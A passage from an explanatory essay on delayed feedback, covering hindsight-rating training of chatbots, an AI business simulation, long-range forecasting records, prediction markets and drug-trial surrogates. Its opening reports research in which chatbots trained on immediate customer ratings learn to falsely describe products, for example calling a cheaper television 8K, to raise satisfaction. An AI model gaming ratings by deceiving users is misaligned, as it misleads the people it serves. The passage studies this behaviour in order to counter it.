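- 0 if the customer buys nothing
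- −1 if the customer buys a product that lacks the required feature
- otherwise, the lowest price of any product with the feature, divided by the price the customer paid

Suppose a customer is choosing among three televisions. Two have 8K resolution; buying the $1,400 one gives a utility of 1, and buying the $1,900 one gives 0.74. The third costs $1,000, lacks 8K resolution and gives a utility of −1. If the customer rates the chatbot as soon as the conversation ends, one that falsely claims the $1,000 set has 8K resolution will probably get a higher rating than an honest one, because the customer expects a bargain.

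Liang and colleagues describe the difference between the two ratings in terms of expected utility:

early rating = expected utility, given what the customer believes after the conversation

hindsight rating = expected utility, given the simulator's model of the world

The chatbot can raise the early rating by changing the customer's beliefs. It can also influence which television the customer buys, but the simulator determines the television's features independently of the conversation. A 4K set remains 4K even if the chatbot claims it is 8K, so false optimism does not raise the later rating.

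The simulation has to run long enough for the important consequences to appear. If people discount each period by a factor γ and the simulation covers n periods, then it leaves out at most

γⁿ

of the possible range of utility. With γ = 0.9 per year, 22 simulated years reduce this to about a tenth. With γ = 0.99, it takes about 230 years. Shopping is an easy case, because one step is enough to show whether the television has the feature.

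Liang and colleagues trained two small chatbots, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and judged which of two shops had given better service. They collected 10,000 such comparisons for training on each task. For Llama-2-7B, the results on a scale from −1 to 1 were:

| Training | Customer's rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Early ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
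| Hindsight ratings, large simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight ratings, chatbot's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With early ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell. These results are for a chatbot that kept generating new answers during training. When it learned from a fixed set of comparisons instead, true utility was −0.51, which suggests that optimizing harder for the early rating lowers true utility more. The pattern was similar for chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses. Quick ratings from real users can cause related problems, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o (described below).

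Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online. Each person had a shopping task, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

| | Trained on early ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
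|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who returned the product | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people could hardly tell the two chatbots apart. More early ratings would only have measured that small difference more precisely, so in this case a later rating was more useful than additional early ones. The experiment isolates the timing of feedback fairly well, since the two versions learned by the same method. It doesn't show the effect of a longer wait, because a typical participant completed the session in about five minutes. The consequences were also simulated, so no participant had to live with a bad television.

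Hindsight training also had some effect outside shopping. On a set of tests for made-up claims, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings and fell to 0.43 after training on early ones. The chatbots were small models from 2023 and 2024, and a more capable model might respond differently to either kind of rating.

### Partial hindsight and inaccurate simulators

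In most of these experiments, the customer learned only about the product they had bought, which Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight. They also tried oracle hindsight, in which the customer learns everything about all three products. Partial hindsight greatly reduced the gap between satisfaction and true utility, and oracle hindsight aligned the two.

One of their examples shows what partial hindsight misses. A customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models have them, at $950 and $770. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight says that only the $950 model meets the requirement, so the customer buys it. The racks do adjust, and the customer never finds out that the other model would have cost $180 less. Most real outcomes give only partial hindsight, as in the bandit problems described above, and waiting longer doesn't reveal how the other options would have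 turned out.

The simulator can also be wrong. When Liang and colleagues used the chatbot's own small model as the simulator, it predicted outcomes less accurately, but true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. They argue that the simulator's mistakes do not depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so they give the chatbot no incentive to lie.

This argument covers deception but not bad advice given in good faith. Suppose cheap televisions last as long as expensive ones in a simulator but not in reality. A chatbot trained on the simulator's outcomes would learn to recommend cheap televisions and describe them honestly, and its customers would be disappointed three years later. The small simulator did well partly because its task was easy, since a list of features already contained the correct outcome. No such list exists for advice about a pension or a career, and Liang and colleagues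 accept that a simple simulation may be insufficient when causes interact over a long period.

### An agent with a business to run

In a business, each decision changes the conditions for later ones, and the owner sees the combined result of all of them. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces SMB Bench, a simulation of such a business. An AI model spends 90 simulated days buying fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler that supplies walk-in shoppers and six regular customers, such as restaurants.

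Every morning the model looks up records, compares suppliers' offers and places orders. Each day begins as a new conversation, so the model has access to earlier days only through its notes and the business records. If the warehouse can't fill a regular customer's order, the model can pay about two and a half times the wholesale price to have the missing goods bought at a local market. Otherwise the customer receives less than they ordered.

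Bansal and colleagues ran each of six businesses through three kinds of quarter that look identical to the model on the first day. In normal quarters, regular customers tolerate short deliveries. In customer-loss quarters, they gradually order less, and three weeks of deliveries that are 10% short lose two-thirds of their business. In supplier-shock quarters, customers react the same way, and the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21.

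Sixteen models completed 859 runs. Only three of them earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, which orders enough to cover recent demand plus a small buffer and never changes. A scripted expert, which protects all customers from the first day and combines orders to save fees, made $10,795 per quarter, more than any model. A program with perfect knowledge of the future made $16,923. A selection of the results, in dollars of profit per quarter:

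| Buyer | All quarters | Normal | Customer loss or supplier shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 7,749 | 10,145 | 6,551 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7,275 | 12,545 | 4,640 |
| Fixed buying rule | 6,412 | 10,051 | 4,592 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 907 | 9,401 | −3,340 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −3,036 | 7,745 | −8,426 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −8,667 | −117 | −12,942 |

Claude Opus 5.5 finished within $650 of the fixed rule in normal quarters but almost $8,000 behind it in the harder ones. It therefore struggled less with routine vegetable buying than with the later effects of its decisions on the business. Some of the drop has a more immediate cause, the failing supplier, which appears in half of the harder quarters.

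### Seeing, attributing and acting

A model can lose money to a delayed effect because it misses the effect, attributes it to the wrong cause, or identifies the cause but doesn't act on it. A shorter delay would mainly help with the first two.

Some effects of an order never show up in the records. When a shelf is empty, the sales log doesn't record the shoppers who left with nothing, so a model that relies on past sales will underestimate demand. All nine models that Bansal and colleagues studied in detail bought less produce than the fixed rule, by 5% to 42%, and those that bought less also tended to earn less. Failing to account for the missing sales was only part of the reason they bought less. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model had written down its own demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that amount.

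Falling orders from regular customers are visible, but their cause lies days or weeks earlier. Customers reacted to shortfalls in 323 quarters, and the models' writing connected the falling orders with their own short deliveries in only 69 of them (21.4%). In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 attributed the decline to outside demand on day 33 and did not start protecting customers until day 71. Players of the beer game similarly blamed outside events for swings they had caused themselves.

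In both the normal and the customer-loss version of one business, Grok 4.7 wrote that eight days of records showed no sign that shortfalls reduce later orders, and decided to leave customers unprotected until it saw such damage. This did no harm in the normal version, but in the customer-loss version, orders from the unprotected customers fell to between 11% and 20% of their usual level. Eight days is too short to rule out an effect that builds up over weeks, and under a policy of waiting for proof, the business loses orders before it starts protecting customers.

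In one run, Gemini 4 Argon found a quicker way to identify the cause. It protected two customers on day 2 and left the other four exposed. By day 10, the four exposed customers had cut their orders by almost half, while the two protected customers had not changed theirs. The model protected everyone that morning. A comparison group can make the cause clear as soon as the effect appears, although the effect itself still takes just as long to appear.

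Models often failed to act on the cause even after identifying it. A model both wrote down the connection and protected all six customers within three days in only 12 of the 323 quarters (3.7%). Grok 4.7 recorded the connection in 26 runs but never acted within three days. Models also neglected other problems they had noted. After seven days without broccoli, GPT-6 Astra wrote that it would try a modest increase, but it was out of broccoli on nine of the next ten days. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol raised their orders in only eight of 50 cases where they had noted a need for more stock after a shortage. When Bansal and colleagues replayed those episodes with the noted orders in place, the value of the quarter rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

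*The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002) reports a similar result in people. Participants knew what made a task complex but could not cope with it, whatever the format of the feedback. Faster feedback is unlikely to solve this problem, because participants already understood the source of the difficulty.

The figure of 3.7% makes the models look worse than they were, because a model that protects every customer from the start has no losses to diagnose and doesn't count among the 12. By day 14 in the customer-loss quarters, Gemini 4 Argon protected all its customers, and GPT-6 Astra covered 93.5% of the products its customers ordered. The notes are also an incomplete record of why the models acted.

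A fairer test of learning is whether a model increases its protection more when customers react to shortfalls than when they don't. Between day 14 and day 88, none of the 15 models with suitable data did so reliably. Claude Fable 5.1 increased its protection by 13 percentage points in customer-loss quarters but by 26 points in normal ones, where protection was less useful. The test can't detect what a model learned in the first two weeks, and models that had already reached full protection had no room to improve.

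### Training on the rest of the quarter

Bansal and colleagues also tried to train a smaller open model, Qwen, to do better. They first scored single decisions about how many onions to order, so the reward came every morning instead of after 90 days. The daily scores rose, but profit over the full quarter fell, and the skill did not carry over to other businesses. The daily score was a surrogate that left out several effects of an order. Onions share a truck with other goods, and suppliers charge extra for small loads. Unsold onions also take up space the next day, and money spent on them isn't available for carrots.

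Their next method gave rewards for the final result but shortened the wait. They took a recorded run by a leading model, restored it to a morning between days 60 and 85 and had Qwen3.8-27B finish the quarter four times. An attempt earned 1 if it ended with more profit than the original run and 0 if it didn't. The size of the update then depended on

(reward − average reward of the four attempts) / average reward

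If one of four attempts succeeds, the success gets a weight of +3 and each failure gets −1. If all four succeed or all four fail, the model learns nothing from them. The simulation, unlike a real business, could replay a month, and all attempts from the same morning faced the same chance events, so differences in profit among them came from the model's decisions and not from luck.

Rewards in dollars worked less well than a simple pass or fail. A run that broke down counted as a loss of $65,000, so any attempt that reached the end looked excellent by comparison. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this encouraged long, poor attempts. In training from the same mornings, the share of attempts that reached the end fell to 69% with dollar rewards, compared with 94% with pass or fail.

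They tested the trained model on a business that had played no part in training, over 12 quarters:

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Average result per quarter | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Quarters with losses over $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Times per quarter it withdrew protection from customers | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Recognised the effect of empty shelves on sales | 84.7% | 85.6% |

The difference in profit is $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133, so a 95% interval runs from about $700 less profit to about $3,700 more. The change in behaviour is clearer: training hardly affected how often the model recognised the problem, but it made the model stick to its response. This is some evidence that practice on delayed consequences can narrow the gap between diagnosis and action, though it comes from four rounds of training and one test business.

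Better instructions may have helped more than training. On the business used for development, new instructions raised the average result from −$8,599 to $1,216, partly because fewer runs broke down. The instructions included rules, such as protecting all customers from the first day, that the researchers had worked out from delayed consequences in earlier simulated runs. Training raised the result further to $2,419, but this difference was well within the margin of error.

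The trained model still lost money because it kept too little stock. It held enough for 0.89 days on average, while suppliers took 1.32 days to deliver, so it kept buying emergency goods at the local market to protect its customers. This cost $11,868 a quarter, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. In five of the 12 quarters, it lacked the cash for some of this protection. Its instructions to keep stocks of some items low may have contributed to the shortages. The model had dealt with one delayed effect, the loss of customers, in a way that made it more vulnerable to another, delivery time.

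### Limits of a simulated future

A simulator contains only the delayed effects that its designers put in. Bansal and colleagues based walk-in demand on data from real shops, but they set the rule for how regular customers react to short deliveries themselves. They also rejected four other possible problems, such as a drop in suppliers' quality, because these did too little damage in most of the businesses. Their results therefore show how models deal with a serious delayed effect, but are little evidence of how common such effects are in real businesses. A simulator also could not have revealed the danger of the heart drugs mentioned earlier unless its designers had already suspected it.

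Simulated time also leaves out much of what happens during a real wait. Over five years, staff leave, prices change and developers replace the model that gave the advice. SMB Bench reproduces a little of this by making the model rely on its notes. In 15 of its 54 runs, Gemini 4 Argon went at least 40 days without saving any notes, often because the system rejected its entries as too long. Without notes from day 10, a model will have difficulty explaining what happens on day 50.

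Neither RLHS nor SMB Bench varies the length of the delay. RLHS compares ratings before and after an outcome, and SMB Bench compares customers who react with customers who don't. Researchers could change the SMB Bench rule so that customers react after three days, three weeks or two months, while keeping the total loss the same. If models did well with a three-day delay and badly with a two-month delay, the longer delay would explain the difference. If they did equally badly with both, the difficulty would be in finding the cause or acting on it.

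Like a surrogate, a simulator needs checking against real outcomes. Bansal and colleagues could compare a simulated quarter with a real wholesaler's books after three months, but checking a simulator of ten-year outcomes would take a decade or require records of decisions that people made at least ten years ago.

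## Track records of long-range forecasts

There is very little evidence on how accurate forecasts are ten or more years ahead, even though people have published such forecasts since at least the 1960s and checking one that has come due should take little more than looking up the result. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed past forecasting exercises for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and found it difficult to learn much of value from them, often because the forecasters had not written anything that a later reader could score.

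A 1972 forecast that the carbon dioxide concentration would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to score, but some long-range forecasts are too vague. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate a reliable forecast has to be. Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so readers can't distinguish confident claims from guesses. Few exercises included a simple baseline, such as continuing the current trend, to show whether the questions were hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent studies later checked the forecasts.

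Delay can also make a forecast harder to check. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants by 2000. Researchers paid by Open Philanthropy to check it found two sources, but neither had figures for 2000, so the researchers had to estimate. Over a longer wait, an agency is more likely to stop collecting a statistic or change its definition.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

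The best long-range record comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked forecasters precise questions in 1988 and 1997 and could score the last 25-year answers in 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Each group judged how likely 21 candidates, nearly all countries, were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions.

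Forecasters counted as experts if they had worked professionally on the topic. Four of the 13 in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were experts on nuclear weapons, and nine of the 34 were experts on borders. The others were well-educated generalists. Everyone spent about a minute on each country and had to choose a probability in steps of ten percentage points. As a result, 65% of the answers were zero.

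These are the Brier scores (lower is better). The baseline always forecasts the true frequency of change for that horizon, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Topic | Years ahead | Baseline | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
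| | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Experts on nuclear weapons forecast proliferation better than the generalists did. Over 25 years they gave an average probability of 72% to the cases that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the generalists. Experts on borders had no advantage over the generalists. One commentary, *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (2023), suggests that a well-informed newspaper reader misses more about a technical subject such as weapons programmes than about a border dispute.

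The expert advantage is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported significance (p < 0.001) implies. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed nuclear status during the period, and Pakistan's tests followed India's in the same year. Tetlock and colleagues also treat 126 combinations of country and horizon as separate observations in their main comparison, although someone who was right about Pakistan at ten years will usually be right about it at 25.

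The forecasts of nuclear war show how much a comparison between forecasters can depend on one event. In 1997, experts on nuclear weapons put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, and generalists put it at 13%. There was no war, so the experts scored better. If one had broken out by 2007, the experts' average Brier score over the 10- and 25-year forecasts would have been 0.85, worse than the generalists' 0.73. Both groups also put the chance at about 30% within 50 years and about 40% within 100 years, but nobody can fully score those forecasts until 2047 and 2097.

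Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving questions to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. The study counts against the view that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead, though sceptics can reasonably answer that the questions were easy and the period calm. It also suggests that the subject can matter more than the horizon. The follow-up paper *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* measures how well forecasters separated events from non-events, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Forecasts of nuclear proliferation 25 years ahead scored 0.97 for experts and 0.89 for generalists, while forecasts of border changes five years ahead scored 0.86.

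### Short-range accuracy and long-range views

If people who forecast well over two years also forecast well over eighty, their short-range records would show whose warnings about 2100 to believe. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 set out to test part of this. Over four months, 169 people answered questions about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Some questions were due to resolve within two or three years, others at the end of the century. About half the participants were experts in fields such as AI and biology, and the rest were superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that neither group materially changed the other's views.

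By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the organisers published the scores in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had underestimated AI. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, while experts had given 8.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50.

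The two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two trivial rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the first rule, but not the second.

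The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. This is limited evidence against a link, because the groups differed so little in accuracy that their scores could hardly have settled a dispute between them. The questions also came in clusters. Someone who expects all technology to advance quickly would have gained on the AI questions and lost on the hydrogen questions, and the two could cancel out in the total. The correlations show only whose views on 2100 the accurate forecasters share, not whether those views are right. Nobody can score the estimates for 2100 yet, and reciprocal scoring is meant to work around this problem.

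The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. Once these questions resolve, the Forecasting Research Institute can compare the same forecasters' accuracy over two or three years with their accuracy over eight.

The evidence that skill lasts over a single year is somewhat better. Open Philanthropy published data from the Good Judgment Project, the earlier tournament series in which Tetlock and others identified the first superforecasters. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants did no better than chance at picking the more likely side. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance, and about as well as they did at 125 days. Only the longest-running questions were open that early,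 and they may have been easier or harder than the rest. Still, the data fit a slow decline in superforecasters' accuracy better than a sudden collapse.

### AI forecasters

AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters very quickly, but only over short horizons. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, continually asks AI systems about events that haven't happened yet and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters. In spring 2026 Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, reported in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the best AI system's error on questions from prediction markets was still about 50% larger than superforecasters'. By July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were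 statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. Cassi's was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions.

The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, when the institute last collected them from superforecasters. It has extrapolated from them since, and a new round is due in autumn 2026. Entrants can also see the market's price, which casts some doubt on what the market questions measure. According to the pseudonymous critic Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had done worse than the price by August, and none had beaten it by more than luck could explain. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. They may therefore be equal partly because both stay close to a good public forecast.

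Metaculus (2026) runs a stricter test, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. A score of 0 means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals were better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer score of −0.26, a gap far too small to distinguish from zero. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

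In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, an open competition with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI entrants, describes such placings as closer to exhibition results than to a strict head-to-head contest.

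The horizons behind these results are:

| Test | Longest wait behind the result |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | Under three months for Cassi's leading entry, judging by the May date in its name |
| Metaculus professionals against bots, spring 2026 | About five months |
| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | One season |

None of these scores measures how well AI forecasters do over five or ten years. ForecastBench ranks a new system after 50 days, soon enough to be useful to the system's developers, but a ten-year forecast will resolve after the system that made it is out of use.

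In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system answered 7% after five minutes. It also noted that the country does not routinely count colds, so even in 2040 there may be no agreed answer to score the forecast against.

### Grading AI 2027 on the way

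People can start scoring a long-range forecast earlier if it says what should happen along the way. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, describes in steps of a few months how AI companies might automate their own research and build superintelligent systems by the end of 2027. It gives many figures and dates that can be checked before then. In February 2026, the authors graded the predictions for 2025. They estimated that measurable quantities were progressing at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace and found most of the qualitative predictions on schedule. They updated the grading in July.

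The 65% figure is a poor guide to the timing of what comes after 2025 because the scenario does not assume a steady pace. Its later events depend on AI systems greatly speeding up AI research, and most of the markers for 2025 come before that effect is supposed to become large. In the scenario, AI systems surpass the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take about 35 months, until March 2028. Even that date is much too early if the speed-up is weaker than forecast, while a slow start may matter little if it is stronger.

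A good or bad grade should still change someone's mind to some extent. Suppose a reader gives the endpoint a 30% chance. She thinks the early markers would be on schedule with 80% probability if the endpoint is coming on time, and with 40% probability if it isn't. Then markers on schedule should raise her estimate to

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 46%

and markers behind schedule should lower it to about 13%. The size of the change depends on the 80% and the 40%, and the grading provides neither figure. To estimate them from data, one would need many past cases in which both the markers and the endpoint are known, as Athey and colleagues had for job training. There are no such cases for superintelligence.

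The grading can show whether the authors described the near future well. It gives them a reason to revise their dates before 2027 is over, and because the markers are specific, critics can redo the grading themselves. It provides much less evidence about whether automated research will lead to superintelligence. Even a miss at the end of 2027 would refute the date more clearly than the proposed mechanism.

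### Why markets misprice distant events

Prediction markets give a distant event a price today, and traders can profit by correcting a bad one, but they collect that profit only when the event resolves, and their money is tied up until then.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event with a 3% chance happens within ten years. Safe bonds pay 4% a year, so a dollar in bonds grows to $1.48 over that time, while the market pays no interest. A trader who knows the chance is 3% can bet against the event by buying "no", which will pay 97 cents on average. That is worth 97/1.48, or about 66 cents, today, so she buys "no" only if it costs less than that, when "yes" costs more than about 34 cents. She buys "yes" only if it costs less than 3/1.48, or about 2 cents. If "yes" costs between 2 and 34 cents, she does better with bonds. For a contract that resolves in a month, the corresponding range is 3.0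 to 3.3 cents.

Within the wider range, the price depends on people who don't mind forgoing interest on their money, such as enthusiasts who think the event is likely. In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, Page and Clemen (2013) examined a large set of trades and found, as expected, that prices were fairly accurate shortly before resolution, but that for more distant events, unlikely outcomes cost too much and likely ones too little.

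Paying interest on open positions should largely fix this, if the rate matches what traders could earn elsewhere. The American exchange Kalshi pays it, and Polymarket, another exchange, has paid a 4% annual reward on some long-running markets. For traders content with 4%, that would shrink the range in the example to almost nothing. A professional who can make 10% a year on quick bets would still leave prices up to about 45 cents uncorrected, compared with 63 cents without interest.

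It is harder to say whether interest has made prices more accurate in practice. A price that moves after an exchange starts paying interest may have moved because of news, so a fair test would compare identical contracts with and without interest. The accuracy of the longest contracts also won't be known until they resolve. Interest doesn't help with questions that never resolve, and it can't give traders information they don't have.

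### Later answers and harder questions

Forecasters' scores usually get worse as horizons get longer. Tetlock's forecasters answered each question once and had no chance to learn from results during the study, so the decline in their scores shows how uncertainty grows with the horizon, not how delayed feedback affects learning.

Part of the decline reflects how rare change is over short periods, rather than worse judgement. Only 2% of the nuclear questions had resolved yes after five years, against 12% after 25. When change is that rare, almost anyone can get a good Brier score by predicting that nothing will happen. The experts on nuclear weapons did no better than the baseline at five years, but had half its error at 25. On borders, by contrast, the advantage over the baseline shrank from about a third at five years to about an eighth at 25.

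In ordinary track records, the forecast horizon and the feedback delay are the same length. A ten-year forecast is exposed to ten years of possible surprises, and the forecaster waits ten years to learn whether it was right. Poor forecasts at that range may mean that the world is unpredictable or that forecasters have never had enough practice. Better AI forecasters will not by themselves show which explanation is correct. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, gives about 70–30 odds that AI systems will go far beyond the best humans rather than plateau close to the human level. A plateau on short-range questions, where feedback is plentiful, would suggest that there is little left to predict, but on ten-year questions it could equally mean that nobody has yet had the chance to learn.

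Training identical models on short questions, with rewards that arrive after different waits, as suggested above for FutureWorld, would show how much the wait itself slows learning. This comparison is not possible for ten-year questions, because nobody can supply the results sooner.

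## Evidence from drug trials and approvals

Medicine has better records of slow outcomes than forecasting does. Researchers assign treatments at random, record the dates, and often have both an early measurement and the later outcome for the same drug. Doctors and regulators regularly act on the early measurement, so one can check how those decisions turned out.

### Why survival takes years

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two trials of prostate cancer treatments that appeared in the same journal in 2011. One enrolled men whose cancer had spread, about 20% of whom survive for five years. It followed them for a median of 12.8 months, and the trial took three years. The other enrolled men with localised cancer, about 80% of whom survive for five years. It followed them for a median of 9.1 years, and the trial took 18 years.

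Suppose each trial had enrolled 1,000 men on a single day and needed the 247 deaths from the earlier example. At constant death rates, the trial of advanced cancer would record them in about eleven months, and the trial of localised cancer in a little over six years. Both would have to find, randomise and treat the same number of men. Follow-up would cost more in the longer trial, but where a registry reports deaths automatically, the extra cost is small compared with the extra wait. With more men enrolled, the longer trial would reach 247 deaths sooner, but it would test the treatment only over that shorter period.

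A surrogate can reduce the cost of a trial, the wait for results, or both. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming) lists the number of patients, the length of follow-up and the cost as separate things that trial designers want to reduce. A trial testing whether the drug finasteride prevents prostate cancer used a surrogate that mainly reduced the number of patients needed. According to *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996), a trial that looked for symptoms or deaths could have needed more than 50,000 men. Using biopsies to detect cancer instead cut that number to a third, but the biopsies still came after seven years. Biopsy-detected cancer was also a doubtful surrogate, since about 30% of men over 50 have prostate cancer without symptoms and fewer than 3% develop a fatal one.

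### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. Patients with such irregular rhythms (arrhythmias) have almost four times the risk of dying from heart complications, so drugs that suppressed the arrhythmias seemed likely to save lives. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved three of these drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias. Fleming and DeMets recount that nobody had yet tested whether the drugs reduced deaths, and that more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them.

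The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested drugs that suppress extra heartbeats in heart attack survivors whose arrhythmia caused mild symptoms or none. Doctors first gave each patient the drugs openly to find one that worked. A patient could enter the randomised stage only if the extra beats fell by at least 80% and short runs of rapid beats by at least 90%, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. By 30 March 1989, the investigators had recruited 2,309 patients and randomly assigned the 1,727 who qualified to a drug or a placebo.

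*Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months:

| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Patients on the drugs were about 2.5 times as likely to die, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 4.5, and the investigators stopped this part of the trial. The final count was 63 deaths among patients on the drugs and 26 in the comparison group. The investigators continued the trial with moricizine as CAST-II and changed the entry rules to find patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992). They stopped CAST-II early too, because of excess deaths on moricizine.

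The extra beats were a good predictor of death, but they failed Prentice's condition that a surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. The drugs controlled the arrhythmia, which should have helped patients live longer, so the drugs must also have affected survival in some way that the heart recordings didn't show. Fleming and DeMets consider unintended effects of this kind the most important reason surrogates fail. The investigators could not explain the mechanism. Other early warning signs would not have revealed the harm either. Fainting and dangerous but non-fatal rhythms, for example, were equally common in both groups.

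The harm appeared quickly once researchers ran a controlled trial. By the formula given earlier, about 38 deaths are enough to detect a 2.5-fold difference in death rates, and CAST had 78 when this part of the trial stopped. Flecainide had been on the market since 1986, so most of the delay came from the lack of a controlled trial. Pratt and Moye note in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that company data on more than 3,000 earlier patients had given no sign of the danger. Doctors would naturally attribute a sudden death in a patient with a damaged heart to the disease unless a placebo group showed otherwise.

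If the drugs had harmed all 200,000 users as much as they harmed CAST's patients, they would have caused about 9,400 extra deaths in ten months. In *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997) looked for signs of these deaths after a popular book had compared the toll to the losses in a war. The American death rate from coronary disease fell steadily from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 103 in 1990, with no visible rise while the drugs were popular. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the figures rule out 6,000 to 25,000 extra deaths a year.

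This is good evidence against the largest estimates. But even 6,000 deaths would have added only about 2.4 deaths per 100,000 people, and a smaller number could easily go unnoticed in national statistics. Waiting longer would not have helped, because the statistics contain no comparison group. Once CAST supplied one, doctors responded quickly, and sales of drugs of this type fell by 75%.

CAST answers the question only for patients like those it enrolled. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors have extended the result to other conditions, such as thickened heart muscle and stable coronary disease, without direct evidence. Avoiding flecainide may be wise for those patients, but the outcome data needed to confirm this are missing.

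Other surrogates have failed in similar ways, and some have worked. Fleming and DeMets report these results:

| Treatment | Early measurement | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
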